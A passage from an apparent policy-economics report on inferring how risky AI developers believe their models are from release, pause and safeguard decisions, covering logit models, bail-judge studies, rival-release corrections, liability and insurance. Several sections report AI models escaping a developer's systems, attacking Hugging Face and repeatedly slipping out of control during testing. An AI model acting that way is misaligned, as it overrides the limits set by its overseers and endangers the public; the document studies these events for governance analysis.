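with one term in the denominator for each option. This is the multinomial logit model, and with two options it reduces to the logistic regression that Falconer and colleagues used.

The fitted weights give implicit prices. If a road agency is equally likely to choose either of two routes that differ only in that one costs $10 million more and spares 100 homes, the agency acts as if sparing a home is worth $100,000. The agency's surveys can supply the number of homes and the construction cost, so the analyst only has to infer how the agency values them. An AI developer's decision also depends on its probability of catastrophe, which nobody else can look up, and the fit cannot separate that probability from the weight the developer gives to the harm.

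A further difficulty is that the logit model's values are in units of the random part's typical size. If the example company released 39 models and withheld one, the logit model implies that releasing was better than waiting by about 3.7 of these units. The analyst can convert the units into dollars only if the money at stake varied enough between decisions to affect the company's choices. With only one model withheld, there is almost no variation in the choices to explain.

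The logit model's predictions also depend on how the analyst lists the options. McFadden's survey describes people who are equally happy with a pony or a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle in another colour, half should still choose the pony, but the logit model predicts that only a third will. Suppose the example company is equally likely to release an AI model or wait. If the analyst lists "release on Monday" and "release on Tuesday" as separate options, the logit model will predict that the company waits only a third of the time. Developers have many slightly different ways to release an AI model, so an analyst who lists them all could badly underestimate how often a company would wait.

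Later work on roads in Norway gives an idea of the data required. *What Determines Decision‐Makers’ Preferences for Road Investments* fitted a multinomial logit model to the Norwegian parliament's choices for its 2002–2011 transport plan. Members selected 184 of 1,121 independent projects, so the data included more than 900 rejections. An assessment sheet for each project listed its expected effects on society. Standard cost–benefit analyses already include most of the factors that explained the choices.

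In *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, Fridstrom and Elvik (1997) studied how regional road administrators ranked competing projects. Costs and benefits had a statistically significant but only marginal effect on the rankings. Testing in the same way whether a developer's choices respond to its test results would require many withheld models as well as many releases.

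### Bail judges

Parole and road studies compare decisions with the facts of each case. A study of bail judges also uses what happened afterwards, which makes it possible to detect mistaken beliefs. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2024) examines how New York City judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's rules, they are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court.

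Rambachan began with all 1.46 million arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. About 758,000 led to a decision on pretrial release, and the main sample contains about 569,000 of these decisions, made by 265 judges. Judges released 72% of the defendants. The tests cover the 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases.

The test allows each judge to have any threshold, to vary it with a few recorded characteristics such as the defendant's race and age, and to know things about defendants that the records leave out. Among defendants who share those characteristics, a judge with accurate beliefs should release the ones less likely to miss court and detain the rest. If a group of released defendants misses court more often than a group of detained defendants possibly could have, the judge has ranked the two groups wrongly.

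Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have missed court. Rambachan gets around this by using the courts' rotating calendar, which assigns judges to shifts almost at random. Lenient and strict judges in the same courtroom therefore see similar defendants. An example with invented numbers shows how this helps.

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants in some group, and 9 of them miss court. Even if all 10 detained defendants would also have missed it, the total for the group is at most 19 in 100.
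2. A strict judge sees the same kind of defendants but releases only 70 of every 100, and 7 of them miss court.
3. At most 12 of the strict judge's 30 detained defendants would have missed court, because the total cannot exceed 19. That is 40%.
4. Suppose the strict judge also releases defendants from another group, of the same race and age, and 45% of them miss court. The judge would have done better to detain more of that group and fewer of the first, whatever the threshold.

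After correcting for the number of tests, Rambachan found errors of this kind for at least 20% of the 25 judges when judges could treat defendants differently by race and age. When they could do so by race and by whether the charge was a felony, the figure was 32%. The judges treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. In every case, the worst errors involved defendants whom a statistical model put near the top or bottom of the risk scale.

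Even with this much evidence, the method shows only how a judge's beliefs differ between groups. Rambachan gives an example in which the true chances of missing court are 80% in one group and 20% in another. A judge who believes they are 67% and 33% and a judge who believes they are 75% and 43% under-react to the difference between the groups to the same degree, so the measure gives the same result for both.

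The test depends on assumptions that limit what judges care about and how detained defendants might have behaved. Rambachan proves that if either assumption is dropped, a judge's decisions could always be consistent with accurate beliefs. A wrong assumption could also mislead, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. A judge may be reluctant to detain people with certain family circumstances that the data don't record. If those people are also more likely to miss court, the judge's sympathy could look like a poor prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig add that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges today.

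The amount of data is still barely sufficient. Recording each characteristic of a defendant as one of two values would have produced 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on other judges' decisions to predict each defendant's risk, and sorted defendants into ten bands. A developer has only a few dozen releases, which differ from one another in at least as many ways as defendants do, and there are no earlier catastrophes on which to train a model to sort them.

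### What a developer's record would need

A version of the bail test for AI would need two companies to make independent decisions about the same model. If a lenient company released it and nothing went wrong, the analyst would learn something about a strict company that had withheld it. In practice, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic each decide only about their own models, so nobody learns what a withheld model would have done in public.

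Combining the records of several companies would give the analyst more decisions, but it would require the strong assumption that the companies have the same values and the same private information. Rambachan criticises an earlier study of the same New York courts for assuming this about judges by pooling them all. Developers may differ more than judges do, because each has its own investors, tests and view of how much harm to strangers should count. If one company releases everything and another withholds a tenth of its models, a pooled fit would describe neither company accurately.

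The smaller decisions that come before a release are a more promising source of data. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem implies that a few close decisions can be more informative than many easy ones, and the decision about when to stop testing is nearly always close. A company that releases after nine days of testing has judged that the ninth day was worth the delay and that a tenth would not be.

Suppose the example company loses about $22 million for each day of delay ($2 billion spread over three months). It expects the ninth day of testing to remove 2% of the original risk and a tenth to remove 1%. Paying for the ninth day implies that the original risk is at least $22 million/(0.02 × $500 billion), or 0.22%. Declining the tenth implies that it is at most $22 million/(0.01 × $500 billion), or 0.44%. This one decision gives both a lower and an upper bound on the risk, which the 40 releases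 could not.

Both limits depend on how much the company expected each day of testing to achieve. Test plans and meeting minutes from the final week before a release could settle this, and would be more useful than another dozen release announcements.

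## Correcting for what competitors would do

The calculations so far assume that only the example company could release such a model. If a rival releases an equivalent model while the company waits, waiting prevents very little. A release therefore reveals a belief about marginal risk, which is how much one developer's release raises the probability of catastrophe compared with not releasing. Regulators and the public usually want to know the absolute risk, which is the probability that models of that kind cause a catastrophe, whoever releases them.

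### From marginal to absolute risk

Let r be the probability that a rival would release an equivalent model during the wait. If the rival does so, the danger arrives whatever the company decides, so the company's own release matters only with probability 1 − r:

added risk = (1 − r) × absolute risk.

Releasing makes sense only if the added risk is at most B/L. Dividing both sides by 1 − r gives a ceiling on the absolute risk:

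absolute risk ≤ (B/L) / (1 − r).

The example company's break-even probability is 0.4%. If it thinks a rival is 90% likely to release an equivalent model within the three months, the ceiling on the absolute risk is 0.4%/0.1, or 4%. Rivalry can also make waiting more expensive, because customers who go to a rival may not come back. If the gain from releasing now is $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability rises to 2% and the ceiling to 20%.

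| Chance that a rival releases anyway | Ceiling if B = $2 billion | Ceiling if B = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 90% | 4% | 20% |
| 95% | 8% | 40% |

(The fuller rule, which counts the gain that a ruined company never collects, lowers the largest figures. The 20% becomes about 17% and the 40% about 29%.)

The ceiling doubles when r rises from 90% to 95%, and few people could say which figure is right. A release in a close race is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the developer thinks the technology is.

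A decision to wait implies a higher minimum risk after this correction. If the company waits even though it thinks a rival is 90% likely to go ahead, it acts as if the absolute risk is at least 4%, or at least 20% if waiting costs it $10 billion. Similarly, paying $1 billion to halve the risk from its own model implied a risk of at least 0.4% before the correction, but that minimum rises to 4% if a rival is 90% likely to release an equivalent model without the safeguard.

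### When a rival's release is no substitute

The formula assumes that once a rival has released its model, a second one adds no danger. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already use one model to design a weapon, another with the same skills makes little difference. It is less plausible for accidents. A model that might sabotage the company that trained it, or escape from that company's computers, is an extra danger even if a rival has a similar model. If a fifth of the risk from the example company's model would add to the risk from a rival's model, the added risk is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2), or 28%, of the absolute risk, and the ceiling is about 1.4% instead of 4%.

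OpenAI's September pause is an example. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That loss raises the floor on OpenAI's implied probability. But OpenAI paused after a research model escaped from its own systems to the internet, and stopping would prevent another such escape whatever rivals did. An analyst should therefore count the competitive loss but not multiply the floor by ten.

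The formula also assumes that the company would lose as much from a rival's catastrophe as from its own. Suppose the example company would lose $500 billion if its own model were to blame, but only $250 billion if a rival's were. Its expected loss is then $500 billion times the absolute risk if it releases now, and 0.9 × $250 billion, or $225 billion, times the same risk if it waits. The difference is $275 billion times the risk, so the ceiling is 2/275, or about 0.7%. A rival's recklessness therefore raises the ceiling much less when the company expects to lose more from a catastrophe it causes itself.

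The value of r also depends on the length of the delay. If the chance of a rival release is the same every week and adds up to 90% over three months, it is only about 30% over two weeks. The correction would then multiply the ceiling by 1.4 for a two-week delay, compared with ten for a three-month delay.

Finally, a release may lead rivals to move faster. The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 expected a six-month delay to slow the race. If the example company thinks its release will add 0.1 percentage points of risk by making rivals rush, that leaves 0.3 points of its 0.4% for the model itself. With r at 90%, the ceiling on the absolute risk falls from 4% to 3%.

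### What the developers' policies allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both take rivals into account in their safety frameworks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It had also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

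Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on many developers and no single one can control it. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to take the recommended measures if others don't.

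Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets conditions for arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose much of that risk anyway, it has to explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment
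- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. An analyst could compare such an acknowledgment with the decision to release the model, although Anthropic may redact parts of what it publishes.

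Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on rivals. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as that takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
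2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when r is highest. Anthropic can still choose to delay then, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Such a voluntary delay would imply a high lower bound on the risk Anthropic perceived.

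OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

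This exception applies only after a rival has acted, so the analyst does not have to guess how likely OpenAI thought a rival release was. The announcement would also show which decisions relied on the exception. But OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews, so marginal risk can influence a decision without any announcement.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, and that the exception may not survive. An analyst coding a later decision should check which version applied when the decision was made.

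### A break in the record

A change of policy like Anthropic's splits a developer's record into two parts that an analyst can't combine. Suppose the example company, whose break-even probability is 0.4%, has a policy of ignoring what rivals would do, and then drops it. Throughout, it thinks each new model carries an absolute risk of 2% and that a rival is 90% likely to release an equivalent one. It waits under the old policy because 2% is above the break-even probability, and releases under the new one because the added risk is only 0.2%. An analyst who missed the change would conclude that the company's estimate had fallen from above 0.4% to below it, when the estimate had stayed at 2%.

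It is safest to calculate separate ranges for the two periods, with r set to zero in the first and varied in the second. For Anthropic, the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 belongs to the first period. The decisions about Mythos Preview belong to the second, but only just, since version 3.0 took effect the day staff began using the model. People at Anthropic must have discussed the new approach before publishing it, so decisions from the preceding weeks could belong to either period. The old policy also made some allowance for rivals, in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

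Anthropic's decision to drop the old policy is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic may have expected the absolute risk to rise, since a company that expected it to stay acceptably low would seem to gain nothing by withdrawing a promise to keep it low. Or the promise may have required proof of safety that was hard to produce, which could cause long delays even if Anthropic believed its models were safe. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research.

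### The racing model

Competition can lead a developer to accept a risk that it would otherwise refuse, even if everyone knows exactly how large the risk is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) show this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

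A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice can be derived in four steps.

1. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety s. If the second team lets it win, the second team can expect s(1 − e).
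2. To overtake, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it.
3. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that s is no more than Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.25, it accepts a 20% chance, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, it takes no risk. The technology and the leader's beliefs about it are the same in all three cases. An analyst who took willingness to proceed as a sign of confidence would be badly wrong about the first leader, who goes ahead only because losing would be as bad as a disaster.

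Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Giving the teams more information about their capabilities can also increase it, because a leader who knows that its lead is small will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

The percentages come from the model's artificial scale, on which a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with a single prize, while real developers release many AI systems and share the market. An analyst can use the model to judge the direction of an error, but not to estimate r.

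### The most optimistic developer goes first

When there are several developers, the one that worries least will tend to release first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. Each member of such a group may be well-meaning and careful. But if any one of them can act alone, the group's action depends on whoever has the most favourable estimate of its value, and that estimate is likely to be too favourable.

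Suppose five companies have equivalent models, each has a break-even probability of 0.4%, and none expects the others to release. They estimate the added risk of a release at 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.5% and 3%. Only the first company releases, and an analyst correctly infers that it put the risk below 0.4%. But the median of the five estimates is 0.8%, twice that limit. The chance of such a release rises with the number of companies. If each independently has a one in four chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to release, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

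Once the first company has released, an equivalent model is available, so the others may see little added risk in following. Even the company that put the risk at 3% might then release for a small gain. An analyst who treated the five releases as five ceilings of 0.4% would be wrong about four of the companies. Those four companies' earlier restraint is better evidence, because each delay would imply a floor of 0.4% if the analyst could show that the company had finished its model and held it back while nobody else had released one. Outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model, so the public record usually includes the first release but not the delays.

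The first company to release may be the one with the most to gain, such as a company running out of money, or the one that cares least about harm to others, and not the most optimistic one. Companies would then have different break-even probabilities, so the order of release would not match the order of their beliefs.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, for example by acting only if most of the others would agree. A developer that took this advice might wait even if its own estimate was 0.2%, because its competitors' restraint suggested it had overlooked something. Its decision would then reflect the field's views more than its own initial estimate.

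### Is the rival real?

A developer that releases a dangerous model can always say that somebody else would have released one anyway. Nobody can observe r directly, and a developer that wants to release benefits from believing that r is high.

We cannot tell from a developer's choices whether it really holds this belief. A company with r at zero and an absolute risk of 0.3% will behave like one with r at 90% and a risk of 3%, or one with r at 99% and a risk of 30%, because all three see an added risk of 0.3%. This is the same identification problem as with beliefs and values, and a longer record of releases would not solve it.

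The belief that a competitor will release can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each think the absolute risk is 3%, and each would wait if it expected the other to wait. If each instead thinks the other is 90% likely to release, each estimates that its own release adds a risk of only 0.3%. This is below their break-even probability of 0.4%, so both release. The world then faces a 3% risk, and each company thinks it is responsible for at most a tenth of it.

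Even so, the belief may be sincere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves, and that they are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for rules that would remove it, though it risks little by asking as long as nobody expects the rules soon.

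One way to test the claim is to count how often rivals have caught up in the past. If they matched six of a company's last ten models within three months, r is about 60%, and the example company's ceiling is 1% instead of 4%. With only ten cases, though, the 90% confidence interval for r runs from about 30% to 85%, which puts the ceiling between 0.6% and 2.7%.

The analyst can also look at what rivals did when a developer held back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber skills, and OpenAI did not rate any of its models Critical in cybersecurity until September. This suggests a rival release within three months was far from certain in April. The evidence is weak because the companies measure capabilities differently, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the meantime, may have been closer to Mythos Preview than its rating implies. It also relies on hindsight,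 while the inference needs the value of r that Anthropic would have given in April.

A third test is whether the company says the same thing to everyone. If it tells regulators that rivals will catch up within weeks, it should not tell investors that it has a lasting technical lead. The 20% ceiling in the example depends on both a rival that is very likely to arrive within three months and a $10 billion gain from going first. Both can be true if early customers tend to stay, but the analyst should ask for evidence that they do.

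Some developers may believe that their participation makes the world safer, for instance because their customers would otherwise use a rival's less careful model. They would then estimate the added risk of a release as negative, so the release is consistent with any absolute risk, including 50%. No release could count against a company that held this belief firmly enough. The ceiling at r = 0 is therefore worth reporting next to any corrected figure, because it is the highest probability of catastrophe the company could believe in if it accepted responsibility for the whole risk.

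### Developers with a clear lead

A release is more informative when the company has a lead, because both r and B are small. Competitors are unlikely to release an equivalent model, and few customers could switch to one. Suppose the example company is far enough ahead that waiting three months would cost it only $500 million, and that r is 5%. Releasing immediately then implies an absolute risk of at most 0.1%/0.95, or about 0.11%. In the close race, where r was 90% and $10 billion was at stake, the upper bound was 20%.

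A leader's decision to wait is less informative, because it implies only that the absolute risk is at least 0.11%. The most useful decisions are therefore releases by companies with little to lose by waiting and delays by companies with a lot to lose.

The value of r depends on how long the delay is compared with the company's lead. If its closest rival is certain to need six months to catch up, the company can take r to be zero for a three-month delay. For a one-year delay, r is 100%, and waiting would avoid only the risk from the first six months.

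Anthropic's commitment to return to a standard based on absolute risk when its rivals are far behind follows the same logic. If the commitment ever took effect, a release would imply that Anthropic had found a strong argument for safety. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has "clear evidence" of a lead, and a company that wanted to release could easily find the evidence unclear. A finding of no lead would therefore need as much scrutiny as the release.

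Outsiders can start to establish a lead from release dates and scores on public tests. Both cover only the models that companies have chosen to show, and a rival may have an unreleased, stronger one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI published its own scores, and calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin. To compare companies this way, an analyst would need scores for the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. Even then, a lead in predicting text might not be a lead in the particular skill that makes a release dangerous.

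The best evidence would be what the company believed about its competitors when it released the model. Anthropic has to publish a comparison with competitors when it relies on marginal risk, and that could show what it believed. Internal forecasts of rivals' release dates would be better than the published comparison, because staff use them to plan launches and have a reason to get them right.

### Offers to stop if others stop

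If a developer agrees to a joint pause, an analyst can also infer its view of absolute risk without estimating r, because r is zero as long as everyone keeps to the agreement. Suppose the example company and all its rivals sign a binding agreement to pause for three months. The company expects the pause to halve the absolute risk and to cost it only $1 billion, since no customers would leave for a competitor. Signing implies that the company believes the absolute risk is at least 1/(0.5 × 500), or 0.4%.

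If the same company had earlier released a model alone, with r at 90% and a gain of $2 billion, and waiting would have halved the risk, that release would imply a ceiling of 8% on the absolute risk. Together, the two decisions would put that risk between 0.4% and 8%, provided the company's view had not changed in between and the two models were similar.

OpenAI has moved towards such an offer but has not yet made one. Altman talked to staff in September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.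 A company gives up nothing by endorsing unspecified limits, so the endorsement implies a lower bound of zero on its probability of catastrophe. Signing up to a specific limit would imply a higher bound, but the analyst would first have to subtract whatever the company gained from holding its rivals back.

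## Correcting for who gains and who bears the loss

The example company's $500 billion loss is the company's own value. A catastrophe would cost everyone else far more. If it killed ten million people, and each death were valued at $5 million, half the figure that American agencies use, the deaths alone would amount to a $50 trillion loss. With that loss, the same release, worth $2 billion, implies a risk of at most 0.004% instead of 0.4%.

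The 0.004% is the highest added risk at which the release would have been worthwhile for society. It limits the company's own estimate only if the company gave the deaths their full weight. Suppose the company cared only about itself and put the added risk at 0.3%. Releasing would gain it $2 billion against an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so it would release even though society's expected loss was $150 billion. An analyst who used society's losses would conclude that the company put the risk below 0.004%, when its estimate was 75 times that.

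To infer a developer's belief, the analyst must therefore use the losses that the developer counts, which outsiders do not know. If the company gives each dollar of harm to others a weight w, its loss in billions of dollars is 500 + 50,000w.

| Weight on harm to others | L | Ceiling on the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| 10% | $5.5 trillion | 0.04% |
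| 100% | $50.5 trillion | 0.004% |

Even a weight of 1% doubles the loss. The analyst cannot infer w from choices alone and has to look for evidence of it in the law, in insurance and in how the company governs itself.

Society's gain can differ from the company's too. If $1.5 billion of the $2 billion came from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar product from a rival, society gained only about $500 million, and the release was worthwhile for society only if the risk of catastrophe was below 0.001%.

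### Why a company may count only part of the harm

A company cannot pay out more than it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Once the damages exceed the company's value, further harm costs its owners nothing. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court orders, have too little reason to be careful. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover damages they would never have to pay.

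Suppose the example company puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve it. The safeguard is worth $25 billion to society (0.05% of $50 trillion) but only $250 million to the company (0.05% of $500 billion). The company would decline even if it were certain that a court would hold it responsible. It would pay only if it put the risk at 0.4% or more, while society would want the safeguard at any risk above 0.004%. So its refusal is weak evidence that it thinks the risk is small by society's standards.

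Real developers could not pay compensation on this scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. At $5 million a life, that would compensate for about 26,000 deaths. The example company's $500 billion would compensate for 100,000, if investors would still pay that much for its shares after a catastrophe. If ten million people died, the other 9.9 million deaths would not add to its owners' financial loss. The 0.4% ceiling is therefore the same for a disaster that kills 100,000 people and one that kills ten million. It limits the combined probability of all the disasters that would ruin the company.

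A company may also expect to escape some of the blame. If victims could not prove which model had helped an attacker, the company might survive. Suppose it thinks that only one catastrophe in five would ruin it and that the others would cost it nothing. Its expected loss per catastrophe then falls to $100 billion, and the ceiling rises to 2%. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) raises the possibility that the public would bear some or all of the damage from AI, for instance through government compensation. A developer that also expected the government to rescue it would count even less of the damage as its own loss.

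### Lawsuits

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

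The complaint concerns testing, so it is more relevant to the losses developers count when they train and test models internally than to those they count when they release them. Bonta argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. If courts agree, developers will have to count more of the harm they do to others, but only up to what they can pay. The example company could pay for all of a $10 billion accident but only 1% of a $50 trillion one. The state is also asking mainly for court orders and civil penalties, and a penalty need not match the harm.

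Florida's attorney general brought an earlier case, in June 2026, that does concern release. According to Fortune (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it aggressively while concealing serious risks. Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally. Limited liability does not protect an executive from a judgment against him, so such suits could make leaders consider losses that shareholders ignore, although an executive can't lose more than he owns.

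Neither case can explain decisions that OpenAI made before it had reason to expect a suit, so an analyst who raises L because of the cases should do so only for later decisions.

### Insurance

If an insurer would pay for a catastrophe, the company would count less of the loss, but in practice insurers cover so little that the effect is negligible. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the actual figure was lower, but everyone the newspaper asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering insuring itself with investors' money, and Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. A $300 million policy would reduce the example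 company's loss by 0.06%, too little to visibly change any of its implied probabilities.

In 2026 insurers began to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude various kinds of injury and damage arising from generative AI. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use such clauses. *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but had no immediate plans to do so. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that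 insurers cover some losses and exclude others, and that older policies leave it unclear whether some losses are covered.

This retreat does not necessarily mean that insurers think an AI catastrophe is likely. The exclusions also apply to everyday claims, such as defamation by a chatbot, and insurers avoid both risks they think are high and risks they cannot price. Carpenter and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. An insurer whose best guess at the probability of a catastrophe was 0.001% might still refuse to cover it if it could not rule out 1%.

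The policies that insurers do sell reveal little about catastrophe either. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that the maximum payouts on separate AI liability policies range from $2 million to $50 million. If a $50 million policy costs $500,000 a year, the insurer presumably puts the yearly chance of a full claim below 1%. But it would pay the same $50 million whether the harm came to $50 million or $50 trillion, so the price doesn't show how much of that chance the insurer attributes to catastrophes rather than ordinary accidents.

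Governments often deal with judgment-proof drivers by making insurance compulsory. Doing the same for AI developers would be difficult. Anthropic warned in the filing for its planned IPO that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Benefits to the world

A developer that cares about strangers may also count the benefits its model would bring them, which raises B. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's founders told prospective investors they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

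Suppose the example company expects that releasing its model three months sooner will save 40,000 lives through faster medical research. At $5 million each, they add $200 billion to the $2 billion head start. The table shows the ceiling on the added risk for each combination of gains and losses. (The 29% comes from the fuller rule, which counts the lost gain.)

| | Counts only its own loss | Counts everyone's loss |
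|---|---|---|
| **Counts only its own gain** | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| **Counts everyone's gain** | 29% | 0.4% |

In this example, a company that counts everyone's gains and losses has the same ceiling as one that counts only its own. Evidence that a developer is public-spirited is therefore not enough to justify the 0.004% figure. The analyst also needs to know how much good the developer expected from an earlier release.

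The 29% ceiling applies to a company that counts the lives its model would save but not the deaths it might cause. Few people would defend that position openly, but a company could adopt it without meaning to. Cures help sell the product, so its staff have reason to work out the benefits in detail, but perhaps nobody's job depends on working out the harm. A release by such a company would be consistent with a very high estimate of the danger.

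### Precautions with other motives

Precautions can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company may take them without fearing a catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company warned a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says a great deal about the risks to investors and little about the risks to everyone else. Analysts can therefore use the filing as a list of private losses, though it does not give a probability and a dollar amount for each.

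The analyst has to subtract the value of avoiding these losses from the safeguard's cost, as with its other side benefits. If the example company's $1 billion safeguard also cut the chance of a $20 billion lawsuit from 10% to 5%, that reduction would be worth $1 billion in expectation. This would cover the safeguard's full cost, so the floor on the company's implied probability of catastrophe would be zero.

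The law can help an analyst separate these motives. The advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, a California law, if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published that document in May 2026 to comply with the law and with European rules. The campaign says the document omits some promises in the older Preparedness Framework, including one to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. Fear of SB 53 penalties is therefore a better explanation for precautions that the newer document requires than for OpenAI's August pause.

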